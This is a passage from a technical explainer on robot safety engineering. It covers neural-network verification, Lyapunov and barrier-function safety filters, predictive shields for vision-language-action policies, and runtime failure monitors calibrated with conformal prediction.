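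The experiment covers one task, with a change chosen to defeat one method, so it shows how much a narrow policy can lose but not how often this happens. It also suggests that keeping every method isn't always best. A policy that always picked up the bin would have been consistent and robust. But the researchers needed failures with the altered bin to know that this method was better, and in real use those failures come after the change. Real-time chunking avoids part of the conflict because it keeps the robot to one option during a movement without removing the others from the policy.

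### Proving a limit for a small network

Testing a policy covers the situations that occur in the test. A verifier is a program that tries to cover all of them at once, by asking whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. For a network $N$, it looks for an $x$ that satisfies

$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)),$$

where $P$ describes the permitted inputs and $Q$ the forbidden outputs. If the verifier shows that no such $x$ exists, the network obeys the rule for every permitted input. If one exists, the engineer gets a concrete example of the failure.

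Take a tiny network that sets a robot's speed $v$, in metres per second, from the distance $x$ to the nearest obstacle, in metres. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero for negative values:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad v = h_1 - h_2 .$$

The engineer wants to prove that $v$ never exceeds 0.6 for any distance from 0 to 1. The simplest verifier passes the whole range through the network. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible $v$ therefore seems to be $1 - 0 = 1$, which is too high to prove the rule.

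This bound is safe but too pessimistic. It combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, although these occur at different distances. The verifier can improve it by cutting the range into pieces. Between 0 and 0.5 m, $h_2$ is zero and $v$ is at most 0.5. Above a distance of 0.5 m, a piece of width $w$ gives a bound of $0.5 + w$, so five pieces of 0.1 m each are enough to prove the limit of 0.6. With several inputs, the ranges form a box, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 11 distance readings into ten parts gives 100 billion boxes.

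A verifier can also treat each neuron's on and off states as separate cases. When $h_2$ is on, $v = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$ exactly, and when it is off, $v = x \le 0.5$. Two cases are enough here, but a network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017, made such problems manageable by splitting cases only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. A prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Reluplex proved that the networks' advice followed several rules and found inputs for which it broke others, though a single proof could take hours.

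Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN have since improved on it, but network size still limits what they can verify. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write that all existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model. The network they verified has 64 neurons, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, although it has more inputs. The difficulty also depends on how much the permitted inputs vary. A verifier can handle a much larger network if they vary very little, but can fail on a small one if they vary a lot.

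### Proving that a robot returns to its path

Engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$ to show where the robot ends up after many steps, because a limit on each output doesn't show this. The function works like a measure of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the robot must approach the target.

In the earlier example, the hand's distance from its path followed $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + a_t$. With the correction $a_t = -0.4\,x_t$, the distance halves at each step, and $V(x) = x^2$ proves that the hand returns:

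$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) = (0.5\,x_t)^2 - x_t^2 = -0.75\,x_t^2 < 0 \quad \text{for } x_t \ne 0 .$$

With the faulty correction $a_t = 0.2\,x_t$, the same calculation gives $+0.21\,x_t^2$, so the proof fails, as it should.

If the policy is a network, the engineer has to find a suitable $V$, often by training a second network, and then have a verifier check the inequality over a whole region of states. The check also requires equations for how the robot moves. If the real friction or load differs from the values in those equations by more than the proof allows, the proof no longer applies. Even when it applies, the proof shows only that the robot returns to its path, and a person could be in that path.

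### Why images resist proof

Both kinds of proof need an exact description of the possible inputs. For a distance sensor, "between 0 and 3 m" is enough. But a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody has a formula that specifies which combinations could be pictures of a kitchen.

If the engineer permits every combination of pixel values, nearly all the permitted images look like television static. The verifier will find some that make the policy misbehave, but the camera will never produce them. If the engineer permits only slight changes to the brightness of each pixel in one photograph of a mug, the proof covers the camera's noise in that scene. It doesn't cover the same mug a centimetre to the left, because the pixels at the mug's edges change by more than the permitted amount. Proving that the policy follows a rule such as "stop if a hand is within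 half a metre" would require a definition of all images that contain a hand that close.

A proof based on a Lyapunov function also requires predicting the next observation. This takes one line of algebra when the observation is the hand's distance from its path, but for a camera image it would require an exact model of how the whole scene looks after each movement, including the parts the robot didn't touch.

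### What the "verifiable foundation model" verifies

Corsi and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the policy in two and verifying only the part that receives no images. A large controller summarises the images and instructions in a short list of numbers, each between $-1$ and $1$. The verified part, a small safety module, uses this list and readings from simple sensors to choose the action.

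In one version, a simulated wheeled robot drives to a place named in the instruction. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward. The controller is a vision-language-action model with about 256 million weights. The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons and roughly 2,000 weights. Its 27 inputs are 11 distances from a laser scanner and 16 values from the controller.

The verifier checks five rules about these choices. One is that the module must not choose "forward" if the three central distance readings are all below 0.2 m. The rule must hold for every possible list from the controller, whatever errors the large model makes. This is the design's main advantage, because the engineer doesn't have to describe which images are valid.

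The result is weaker than a complete proof. The verifier certified 91.2% of the safety module's input space in this version, and between 77.1% and 99.4% in the others. Its method relies on sampling, so even the certified part may contain violations. In this version they make up at most 0.5% of it, with 99.99% confidence. If the robot encountered all inputs equally often, this would allow unsafe choices in about

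$$0.005 \times 0.912 \approx 0.46\%$$

of its steps. At four steps a second, that is up to 66 an hour, and the bound is higher if the robot spends most of its time in a small part of the input space. The actual number may well be far lower.

For inputs outside the certified part, a separate program checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. In simulated tests, robots with this check broke none of the rules, but the version with the vision-language-action model reached its goal in only 68.2% of attempts, down from 80.1% without the check. A real robot with a related controller had no collisions in 18 runs with the check, but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 15%.

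The rules also cover less than "no collisions" suggests. Neighbouring laser readings are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 0.2 m, an object has to be about 12 cm wide to reach all three central ones. The rule about driving forward, read literally, therefore doesn't apply to a chair leg. An engineer could add a rule for each single reading, but this works only for dangers that the scanner can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot shouldn't put a glass down near the edge of a table. To follow it, the robot has to recognise the glass in the camera image, and nobody can yet verify that part of the policy.

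## How can a separate layer keep the robot within limits whatever the policy outputs?

A separate layer can check every action the policy outputs before it reaches the motors, and change or replace any that would break a limit. Corsi and colleagues used such a check wherever their verifier couldn't certify the safety module. The layer needs the robot's current state and a model of how the robot moves, but it doesn't depend on how the policy computed the action, so engineers can keep the same layer when they retrain the policy.

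### Fixed limits on the motion

The simplest layer compares each command with fixed limits. If a joint may turn between −90° and +90° and the policy outputs 100°, the layer sends 90° instead.

The layer can enforce joint speed limits without changing the hand's direction by slowing all the joints in the same proportion. Suppose the policy asks one joint for 2.0 rad/s and another for 1.0 rad/s, and both have a limit of 1.0 rad/s. Slowing only the faster joint would send the hand in a different direction. Halving both speeds keeps the direction, but the movement takes twice as long.

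A position limit has to allow for braking. If a joint can slow down by at most $a$, its speed at angle $q$ must not exceed

$$\sqrt{2a\,(q_{\max} - q)} .$$

With $a = 10$ rad/s², a joint that is 0.05 rad from its limit may still turn at 1 rad/s.

A torque limit restricts how hard the arm can push. But the motors also need torque to hold the arm up, so the layer has to calculate that torque and limit only the rest. A workspace limit has to cover every link of the arm, because the elbow can leave a permitted box while the hand stays inside it.

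Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a layer with eight such checks, none of which contains learned parameters. The checks cover joint angles, speed and acceleration, forbidden regions, and collisions with the surroundings or the robot itself, among other things.

Joint and speed limits keep working even if every camera fails, because they rely only on the robot's internal sensors. But the engineer has to set them for the worst case, as with the separation and force limits in ISO 10218. They also can't protect a glass that someone has just put on the table.

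### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could use a complex controller without having to verify it. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover it.

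The arm in the separation example needs 0.15 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. Suppose it moves towards a wall at that speed and the switch checks it 20 times a second, so the arm travels 0.05 m between checks. At 0.23 m from the wall, the switch leaves the policy in control because the arm will still have 0.18 m left at the next check. At 0.18 m, waiting for another check would leave only 0.13 m, which is too short to stop in, so the switch hands over to the trusted controller, which brakes and stops the arm 3 cm from the wall. If the policy could speed the arm up between checks, the switch would have to use the higher speed in its calculation.

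ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems, uses the term "run-time assurance" for the same arrangement. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its trusted controller might level the wings or climb instead. Similarly, a two-legged robot's trusted controller has to keep the robot balanced while it slows down.

The engineer only has to verify the switch and the trusted controller. But the policy has either full control or none. If the arm stops in front of the wall and the policy then regains control, it will probably drive the arm toward the wall again.

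### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A safety filter changes the policy's action only as much as necessary. The engineer first defines a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safe set is then

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x \mid h(x) \ge 0\} .$$

To keep the robot in this set, the filter enforces a condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

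$$\dot h \ge -\gamma\, h .$$

The robot's maximum allowed speed toward the boundary decreases as it gets closer, and at the boundary $h$ must not decrease. If the robot always has an action that satisfies this condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

In one dimension, let $h$ be the distance $d$ between the hand and an obstacle, and let the gain $\gamma$ be 2 per second. A hand that approaches at speed $v$ reduces the distance at that rate, so $\dot h = -v$ and the condition becomes

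$$v \le 2d .$$

At 0.3 m the limit is 0.6 m/s, so a command of 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.1 m the filter cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s. If the policy keeps outputting 0.5 m/s, the filter starts to slow the hand at 0.25 m. The distance then shrinks as $0.25\,e^{-2t}$, to 3.4 cm after one second and 0.5 cm after two, and never reaches zero.

A higher gain interferes less but requires harder braking. *VLSA* uses a gain of 10 per second, which would not change the request for 0.5 m/s until the hand is 5 cm away. While the hand follows the limit, it must decelerate at $\gamma v$. At 0.5 m/s this is 1 m/s² with a gain of 2 and 5 m/s² with a gain of 10. The arm in the Simplex example can brake at 3.3 m/s², less than the higher gain requires.

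In three dimensions, the filter looks for the permitted action $u$ closest to the policy's action:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\gamma\, h(x) .$$

Here $f$ describes how the robot moves without a command, and $g$ describes how a command changes the motion. Suppose the hand is 0.1 m from a wall, and the policy commands a speed of 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. With a gain of 2, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. Solving this problem takes *VLSA*'s software 0.36 ms per step, about a fiftieth of the time its policy takes.

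The condition is harder to satisfy when the obstacle moves. If a person's hand is 0.1 m away and approaching at 1.0 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.8 m/s. It may be unable to move that fast, or there may be a wall behind it.

### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

The distance to an obstacle isn't enough to judge the safety of a heavy arm. At 1.0 m/s and 0.10 m from the wall, the arm in the Simplex example hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 0.15 m to stop. Reachability analysis calculates from which states the robot can still avoid failure. It gives each state a value:

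$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, h(x),\ \max_u V(x_u) \Big\},$$

where $x_u$ is the state that follows $x$ if the robot takes action $u$. A state is therefore only as safe as the smaller of its current margin and the best margin the robot can keep from then on. The software divides the possible states into cells, starts with $V = h$ in each cell, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

For the braking arm, the result is

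$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$ m in this case, so a collision is unavoidable. Besides the values, the analysis yields the safest action for every state. A filter can let the policy act freely as long as $V$ will stay positive, and otherwise use the safest action.

The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 such variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With only ten cells per variable, the software has to calculate $10^{14}$ values, and storing them at four bytes each would take 400 terabytes. The position of a single obstacle adds three variables and multiplies the number of cells by 1,000.

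A predictive safety filter avoids this by looking only at the robot's current state. At every step it searches for a short plan of $N$ actions:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 .$$

The plan must obey the robot's equations of motion, stay in the safe set throughout, and end in a state known to be safe, such as standstill. The robot executes only the first action, and the filter then plans again. If it finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the old one, which ends safely. According to *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), safety filters typically require that the robot can still reach a safe state after the proposed action.

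For the seven-jointed arm, a plan of 20 steps contains 20 × (14 + 7) = 420 unknown numbers. The work for standard solvers grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables per step, so doubling the variables multiplies the work by about eight. In the reachability grid, doubling the state variables from 14 to 28 would raise the number of cells from $10^{14}$ to $10^{28}$. However, the predictive filter must finish its calculation within every control step, and with complicated obstacles it may miss a plan that exists.

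### Tests on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* added a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The filter needs the obstacle's location, so a vision-language model first uses the scene and the instruction to identify the obstacle most likely to get in the way. A second network finds this object in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around these points and keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, away from it.

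The tests used SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles near the target or in the robot's way. In 1,600 simulated runs per policy, the filter prevented most collisions and raised the success rate. Without it, the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target.

The filter didn't help with every kind of task. When the policy could also turn the hand, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

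Zhong and colleagues at a Chinese robotics company tested a predictive shield on LIBERO's long tasks, with 600 simulated runs per configuration. The software generates up to 16 candidate action chunks, and the shield rejects any that would break a fixed limit or leave the robot unable to stop safely. In the full version, a learned model also predicts how each candidate would turn out over the next two seconds and ranks them. The model can reorder the permitted chunks, but it can't permit one that the shield has rejected.

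| Layer | Runs with a collision, without → with layer | Task success, without → with layer |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, hand moves but doesn't turn | 81.3% → 22.1% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| AEGIS, hand moves and turns | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Predictive shield alone | 18% → 4% | 54% → 55% |
| Predictive shield with learned ranking | 18% → 3% | 54% → 62% |

The collision rates of AEGIS and the predictive shield aren't comparable, because SafeLIBERO deliberately puts obstacles in the robot's way. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simpler shield that only checked whether the next step would cause a collision. Collisions still occurred in 11% of runs with this shield, compared with 4% when the shield also checked the stopping distance.

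A run can count as a success even if the robot knocks something over, so neither column shows how often the robot completed its task without a collision. With AEGIS and no turning, 77.9% of runs were free of collisions and 68.1% succeeded, so between 46.0% and 68.1% were both. Without the filter, the share was at most 18.7%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this combined rate, called safe success, as its main measure.

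### When the model or the sensors are wrong

*VLSA* proves that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the software has found the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both it and the hand. There were still collisions in over a fifth of the runs. In the tests, the networks sometimes picked the wrong object or located it badly. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, which can make the obstacle seem smaller than it is. The filter guarded only the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

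Even with a small measurement error, the barrier condition can fail to prevent a collision. If a sensor overstates the distance to an obstacle by 5 cm, the filter with a gain of 2 still lets the hand move at 0.1 m/s on contact. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from each reading. If the error can be up to 5 cm in either direction, the hand then stops between 0 and 10 cm from the obstacle. This is safe, but it may keep the robot from reaching a cup close to a vase.

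*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and tracks the moving hazard in the camera image. Across six simulated conditions, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of runs, and safe success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. In the condition where the hazard moved 50 mm and then stopped, the robot hit it in 73% of runs without a filter, 42% with an adapted version of AEGIS and 25% with the extended filter.

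The filter also reduced contact with the hazard on a real arm, from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. With so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could be from 4% to 46%.

Agarwal presents these as measured improvements and doesn't claim a guarantee. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. The software updates the hazard's position every five control steps, or four times a second. The simulated hazards moved at 50 mm/s, so they travelled about 1 cm between updates, but a person's hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 25 cm. When no permitted action exists, the software executes the policy's original action. A filter meant to protect people would need a safe fallback in that case, such as a stop.

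The filter's model also has to include whatever the robot is carrying. *VLPSA* (2026) tested a whole-body filter and found that it lost much of its benefit when the model left out the object in the gripper. If the robot holds a knife, a filter that models only the bare gripper can allow the blade to touch someone.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is narrow. Every executed chunk passes the shield's checks, but those checks can't account for a glass pane that the depth sensor misses or a person who steps into the path after the check. Even in simulation, collisions remained in 3% of runs, and in 7% when the software chose at random among the chunks that had passed.

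Engineers can make these errors rarer with better sensors, larger margins and models that overestimate the size of objects. But a filter that uses a neural network to detect obstacles, as AEGIS does, is only as dependable as that network, so the question of whether AI perception may feed a safety function also applies here. The fixed limits underneath the filter don't depend on the network.

### When the filter gets in the policy's way

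A barrier filter can leave the robot stuck. If an obstacle stands directly between the hand and its target, the policy keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps cutting it. The hand nearly stops in front of the obstacle because neither the policy nor the filter moves it sideways. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the robot got stuck in 12% of runs without a shield and in 17% with the shield alone.

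The learned ranking reduced this to 9%, because the software could choose a permitted chunk that also made progress. When the shield rejects every candidate, the robot stops, then tries backing up along its recent path, then generates new candidates, and finally asks a person for help. The ranking takes 590 ms on the robot's own computer, which is too slow for the control loop, so the robot uses the latest ranking available. The shield takes 14 ms and doesn't depend on the ranking.

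English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, argue that ordinary filters react late and have to make large corrections because they check one action at a time. Their software instead corrects a whole chunk of actions while the policy generates it. At each of the ten steps from noise to actions, the software adds up the planned velocities to predict where the hand would go. If the hand would come too close to an obstacle, the software makes the smallest change to the chunk that prevents this, and the policy continues from the corrected version.

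Spreading the correction over several actions makes it gentler. Moving 10 cm sideways in one 0.05 s control step requires a speed of 2 m/s, but over a chunk of ten actions it requires only 0.2 m/s.

On SafeLIBERO, the new method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and succeeded in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the long tasks, it succeeded in 76.8% of runs, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. But the new method had an advantage, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images. The AEGIS figures also match those in *VLSA* and were probably copied from there. The new method took longer, averaging 300 control steps per run compared with 262 for AEGIS.

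A filter can also put the policy in situations that training didn't cover. *VLSA* reports that its filter sometimes moved the hand higher than in the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically and didn't return to the target. In one group of tasks in *VLPSA*, the filter nearly doubled safe success but lowered overall success. The robot failed, without harming anything, when the filter had moved it off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

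*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* describes filters that brake the robot without changing its intended path, so that it stays in positions covered by the policy's training. This works well if the obstacle is a person who will soon move away, but it doesn't get the robot past a stationary object such as a vase.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the training data instead. With the same total number of demonstrations, operators complete some of them along curved paths or further to the left or right, so that the policy also learns what to do from there. To see why this helps, let $D$ measure how far the situations in a set of demonstrations differ from those the robot meets with the filter on. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations is varied, then

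$$D_{\text{mixed}} \le (1-\beta)\,D_{\text{ordinary}} + \beta\, D_{\text{varied}} .$$

On the scale from 0 to 2, if the ordinary demonstrations are at 1.6 and the varied ones at 0.8, a half-and-half mixture is at 1.2 or less. Policies trained on the mixture succeeded more often in tests on a real arm, though the inequality doesn't prove that they will. In the best case, safe success was 90%, compared with 0% for policies trained and run in the ordinary way.

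The varied demonstrations may also teach the policy several routes to the same object. This helps it recover after the filter intervenes, but a person nearby may find it harder to predict which way the arm will go.

### Same motion, different meaning

Handing a baby a toy takes nearly the same motion as handing over a knife. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks like these, one harmless and one dangerous, that require the same skill in the same setting. They trained the policies only on the harmless versions, then gave them instructions for both.

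On a real arm, with 100 attempts per instruction, the policy π0 succeeded 46.0% of the time on harmless tasks and 39.6% on dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin in the tests), the rates were 89% for the harmless version and 82% for the dangerous one. In simulation, further training improved the policies at both harmless and dangerous tasks.

The robot probably failed some dangerous tasks only because it was clumsy, so Chen and colleagues also recorded how often it reached a point just before the harm would occur. In the simulated task of inserting an object into a power socket, π0 got that far in 80% of runs, compared with 78% for the harmless version.

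The pairs from Chen and colleagues, who didn't test a geometric filter, show why one wouldn't be enough. A limit on speed, force or workspace that permits the harmless motion will generally permit the dangerous one too. A rule that keeps knives away from babies would separate the two, but, as with the boiling water, only if the filter can recognise both knives and babies. A distance rule also wouldn't stop the robot from throwing away a wallet instead of rubbish.

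One way to add this understanding is to have a vision-language model assess the task and stop the robot if the task appears dangerous. Chen and colleagues ran such a check at the start of each task and about every 20 steps afterwards. It detected all the electrical, fire and privacy hazards, but none of the dangers to property, such as discarding valuables. Averaged over seven categories, it detected 77% of the hazards. It also raised false alarms in 10% of harmless cases on average, and in 33% of those in the fire category.

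Training the policy to refuse worked better. When half the training data consisted of dangerous instructions followed by a retreat, the real arm completed 2 of 500 dangerous tasks, and its success on harmless tasks hardly changed. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly where the dangerous and harmless versions looked or sounded alike. But the refusal is part of the policy, so the next retraining may weaken it, and the tests provide little evidence about dangers that weren't in the refusal data.

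Another approach keeps the separate layer but learns what counts as a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) trains a network to compress camera images into a short list of numbers and to predict how an action will change them. A classifier marks the lists that correspond to a failure, and reachability analysis on the lists estimates whether the robot can still avoid it. On a real arm, this layer kept the robot from spilling a bag's contents or toppling objects, failures that would be difficult to express as a distance.

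*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid with an image. The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accept constraints in words, but when they worked from camera images, 46% to 72% of the runs on two tasks still had a collision. All these filters depend on the network's predictions, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out, and those predictions may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene.

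A learned filter, like the network that slows an arm near a child, is easiest to justify as an extra restriction on top of fixed limits. Engineers can also remove some hazards, for example by keeping knives in a drawer the robot can't open.

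## How does a robot notice that its policy is failing, and what can it do then?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the policy during use and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It is meant to catch problems that a safety filter won't stop, such as a robot spending ten minutes pressing a lid against the wrong side of a box. Most monitors look for failures of the task. In Agia's tests, a run counts as a success if the robot finishes the task in time, even if it were to bruise someone. Such a monitor can therefore supplement limits on force, speed and workspace but can't replace them.

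### Comparing successive plans

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, runs two detectors side by side. One looks for erratic behaviour, and the other checks whether the robot is making progress.

STAC, the detector for erratic behaviour, compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. Suppose a policy outputs 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the software queries the policy again. The last eight actions of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the scene has developed much as it did in the policy's training data, these two sets of actions should roughly agree.

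Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would cause many false alarms, because a policy that samples at random can go left in one chunk and right in the next even when both are fine. STAC therefore draws between 32 and 256 chunks at each query and compares the two collections. One of its measures is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta},$$

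where $a$ and $a'$ are old plans, $b$ and $b'$ are new ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the similarity $k$ falls with distance.

If each plan in the obstacle example is reduced to its sideways position, 0.3 m left or 0.3 m right, and $\beta$ is 0.36 m², two plans on the same side have a similarity of 1 and two on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.37. If the old and new plans are both split evenly between the sides, all three averages are 0.68 and $D$ is zero. When the robot commits to a side, so that the old plans are split evenly but all the new ones go left, $D$ is 0.32. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, $D$ rises to 1.26.

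The software adds up these values during the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D_i ,$$

where $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. It raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Because of the sum, slight but constant jitter can trigger an alarm as well as a single large jump.

Frequent queries make the detector less sensitive because consecutive plans differ little. On the Push-T task, it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions between queries, 78% with four and 61% with two. Real-time chunking could have a similar effect, since it forces each new chunk to continue the old one. An engineer who uses it with the detector would probably have to compare the chunks before real-time chunking adjusts them.

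### Asking whether the task is progressing

A policy can also fail while its plans agree with each other, for example by steadily carrying a cloth to the wrong place or keeping the arm still. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, at about one image per second, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model must write and answer its own questions about what happened, then conclude with "ok" or "failure". The times are necessary because a slow robot halfway through a task can look like a stuck one.

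The model also needs the video. When it received only the latest image of a task in which two robots close a box, it reported a failure in every successful run, because it couldn't identify the lids as closed without earlier images of them open.

Agia tested Sentinel on diffusion policies, mostly in situations that their demonstrations didn't cover, such as a box of a different size. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does:

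| Test | Failures detected by STAC alone | Failures detected by Sentinel | False alarms in successful runs | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s of 24 s |
| Closing a box, mostly lack of progress | 65% | 96% | 14% | 12.2 s of 24 s |
| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% | 88% | 11% | 8.7 s of 13 s |
| Pushing a real chair under a table | 80% | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

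The times for the three simulated tests come from the runs in altered conditions. The benefit of a second detector is clearest in the cloth task, where the policy typically let go of the cloth too early without hesitating.

The real test consisted of ten failed and ten successful runs. The detector caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in the successful runs. With so few runs, these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74% and a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

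The choice of vision-language model made a large difference. Agia used GPT-4o for the box task and a majority vote over three differently worded requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth task. On the cloth task, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones probably do better, but an engineer still has to check which model works for a task before relying on it.

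Delay is also a problem, because GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. The tests measured the time to alarm by the position in a recording, so they apparently don't count this wait. On the 13-second cloth task, a 14-second response would arrive after the run had ended. Agia argues that lack of progress rarely needs urgent intervention, which is reasonable for a misplaced cloth. But even STAC took several seconds on average to detect erratic behaviour. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers 2.4 m in the 9.6 seconds that Sentinel needed with the chair, so the monitor is far too slow to replace a protective stop.

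### Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold $\gamma$ must be low enough to catch failures but high enough to avoid constant alarms. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing $\gamma$ without assuming a shape for the scores' distribution.

The engineer records, say, 99 successful rollouts and notes the final score of each. To limit false alarms to 5%, the engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-largest score. Now the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. Before the run, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ends up among the top five, and the chance of that is

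$$\frac{5}{100} = 5\% .$$

With $M$ rollouts and a permitted false alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 rollouts and a 5% rate, that is the 95th smallest score.

The software checks STAC's score many times during a run. Repeated checks normally make a false alarm more likely, but these don't, because the score is a sum of values that are never negative and so can't fall. If the score crosses the threshold at any moment, the final score is above it too, so the 5% chance of a false alarm already includes that case.

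Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 rollouts. Agia had only ten for the chair, so even setting the alarm threshold at the largest of the ten scores guarantees only that the rate is at most one in 11 runs, or about 9%.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the engineer might have recorded. Any one set may give a threshold that is somewhat too low or too high. For nine sets out of ten, the actual false alarm rate lies between 2% and 9%. More rollouts narrow this range.

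### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A worn gripper, a new lamp or a retrained policy can break this assumption. Successful runs may then have higher scores than before, and the false alarm rate can rise well above 5%. Similarly, Agia saw many more false alarms after calibrating STAC on the human demonstrations instead of the policy's own rollouts.

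This is awkward because people want a monitor most when conditions have changed. A monitor can still be useful then, but the engineer has to measure its false alarm rate again.

The calibration runs also define what counts as normal. If the robot closed the box but damaged a lid in some of them, the monitor may not raise an alarm when the robot damages a lid later. Agia therefore manually removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter.

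The method also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Doing so would require data from failed runs, which would represent only the kinds of failure that had already occurred.

The chance that an alarm signals a real failure depends on how often the policy fails, as well as on the monitor's false alarm rate. Suppose a robot folds 300 boxes an hour with a 99% success rate, and its monitor catches 97% of failures but also raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In an hour, the monitor catches about three failures and raises about 15 false alarms, so five out of six alarms are false. If the policy failed half the time, 95% of the alarms would be real. Agia writes that a low false alarm rate makes an alarm likely to signal a real failure, but the policies in the simulated tests failed often, which made the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be on a robot that is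 ready for sale.

### Learning from successes, or from failures too

STAC needs many samples from the policy at every query, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs less computation and mainly checks whether the robot's situation is familiar. Like STAC, it doesn't need examples of failure. They point out that nobody could collect examples of every kind of failure, because even a policy for placing a square on a peg can fail in many ways. The square may slip out early, slip out late or end up tilted.

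The best version of the method uses a flow network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. If the robot later observes something unfamiliar, the network's output usually has a larger squared length $\lVert Z \rVert^2$ than typical noise, so this squared length is used as the failure score.

FAIL-Detect also lets the threshold change during the run:

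$$\text{alarm if } s_t > \mu_t + h_t ,$$

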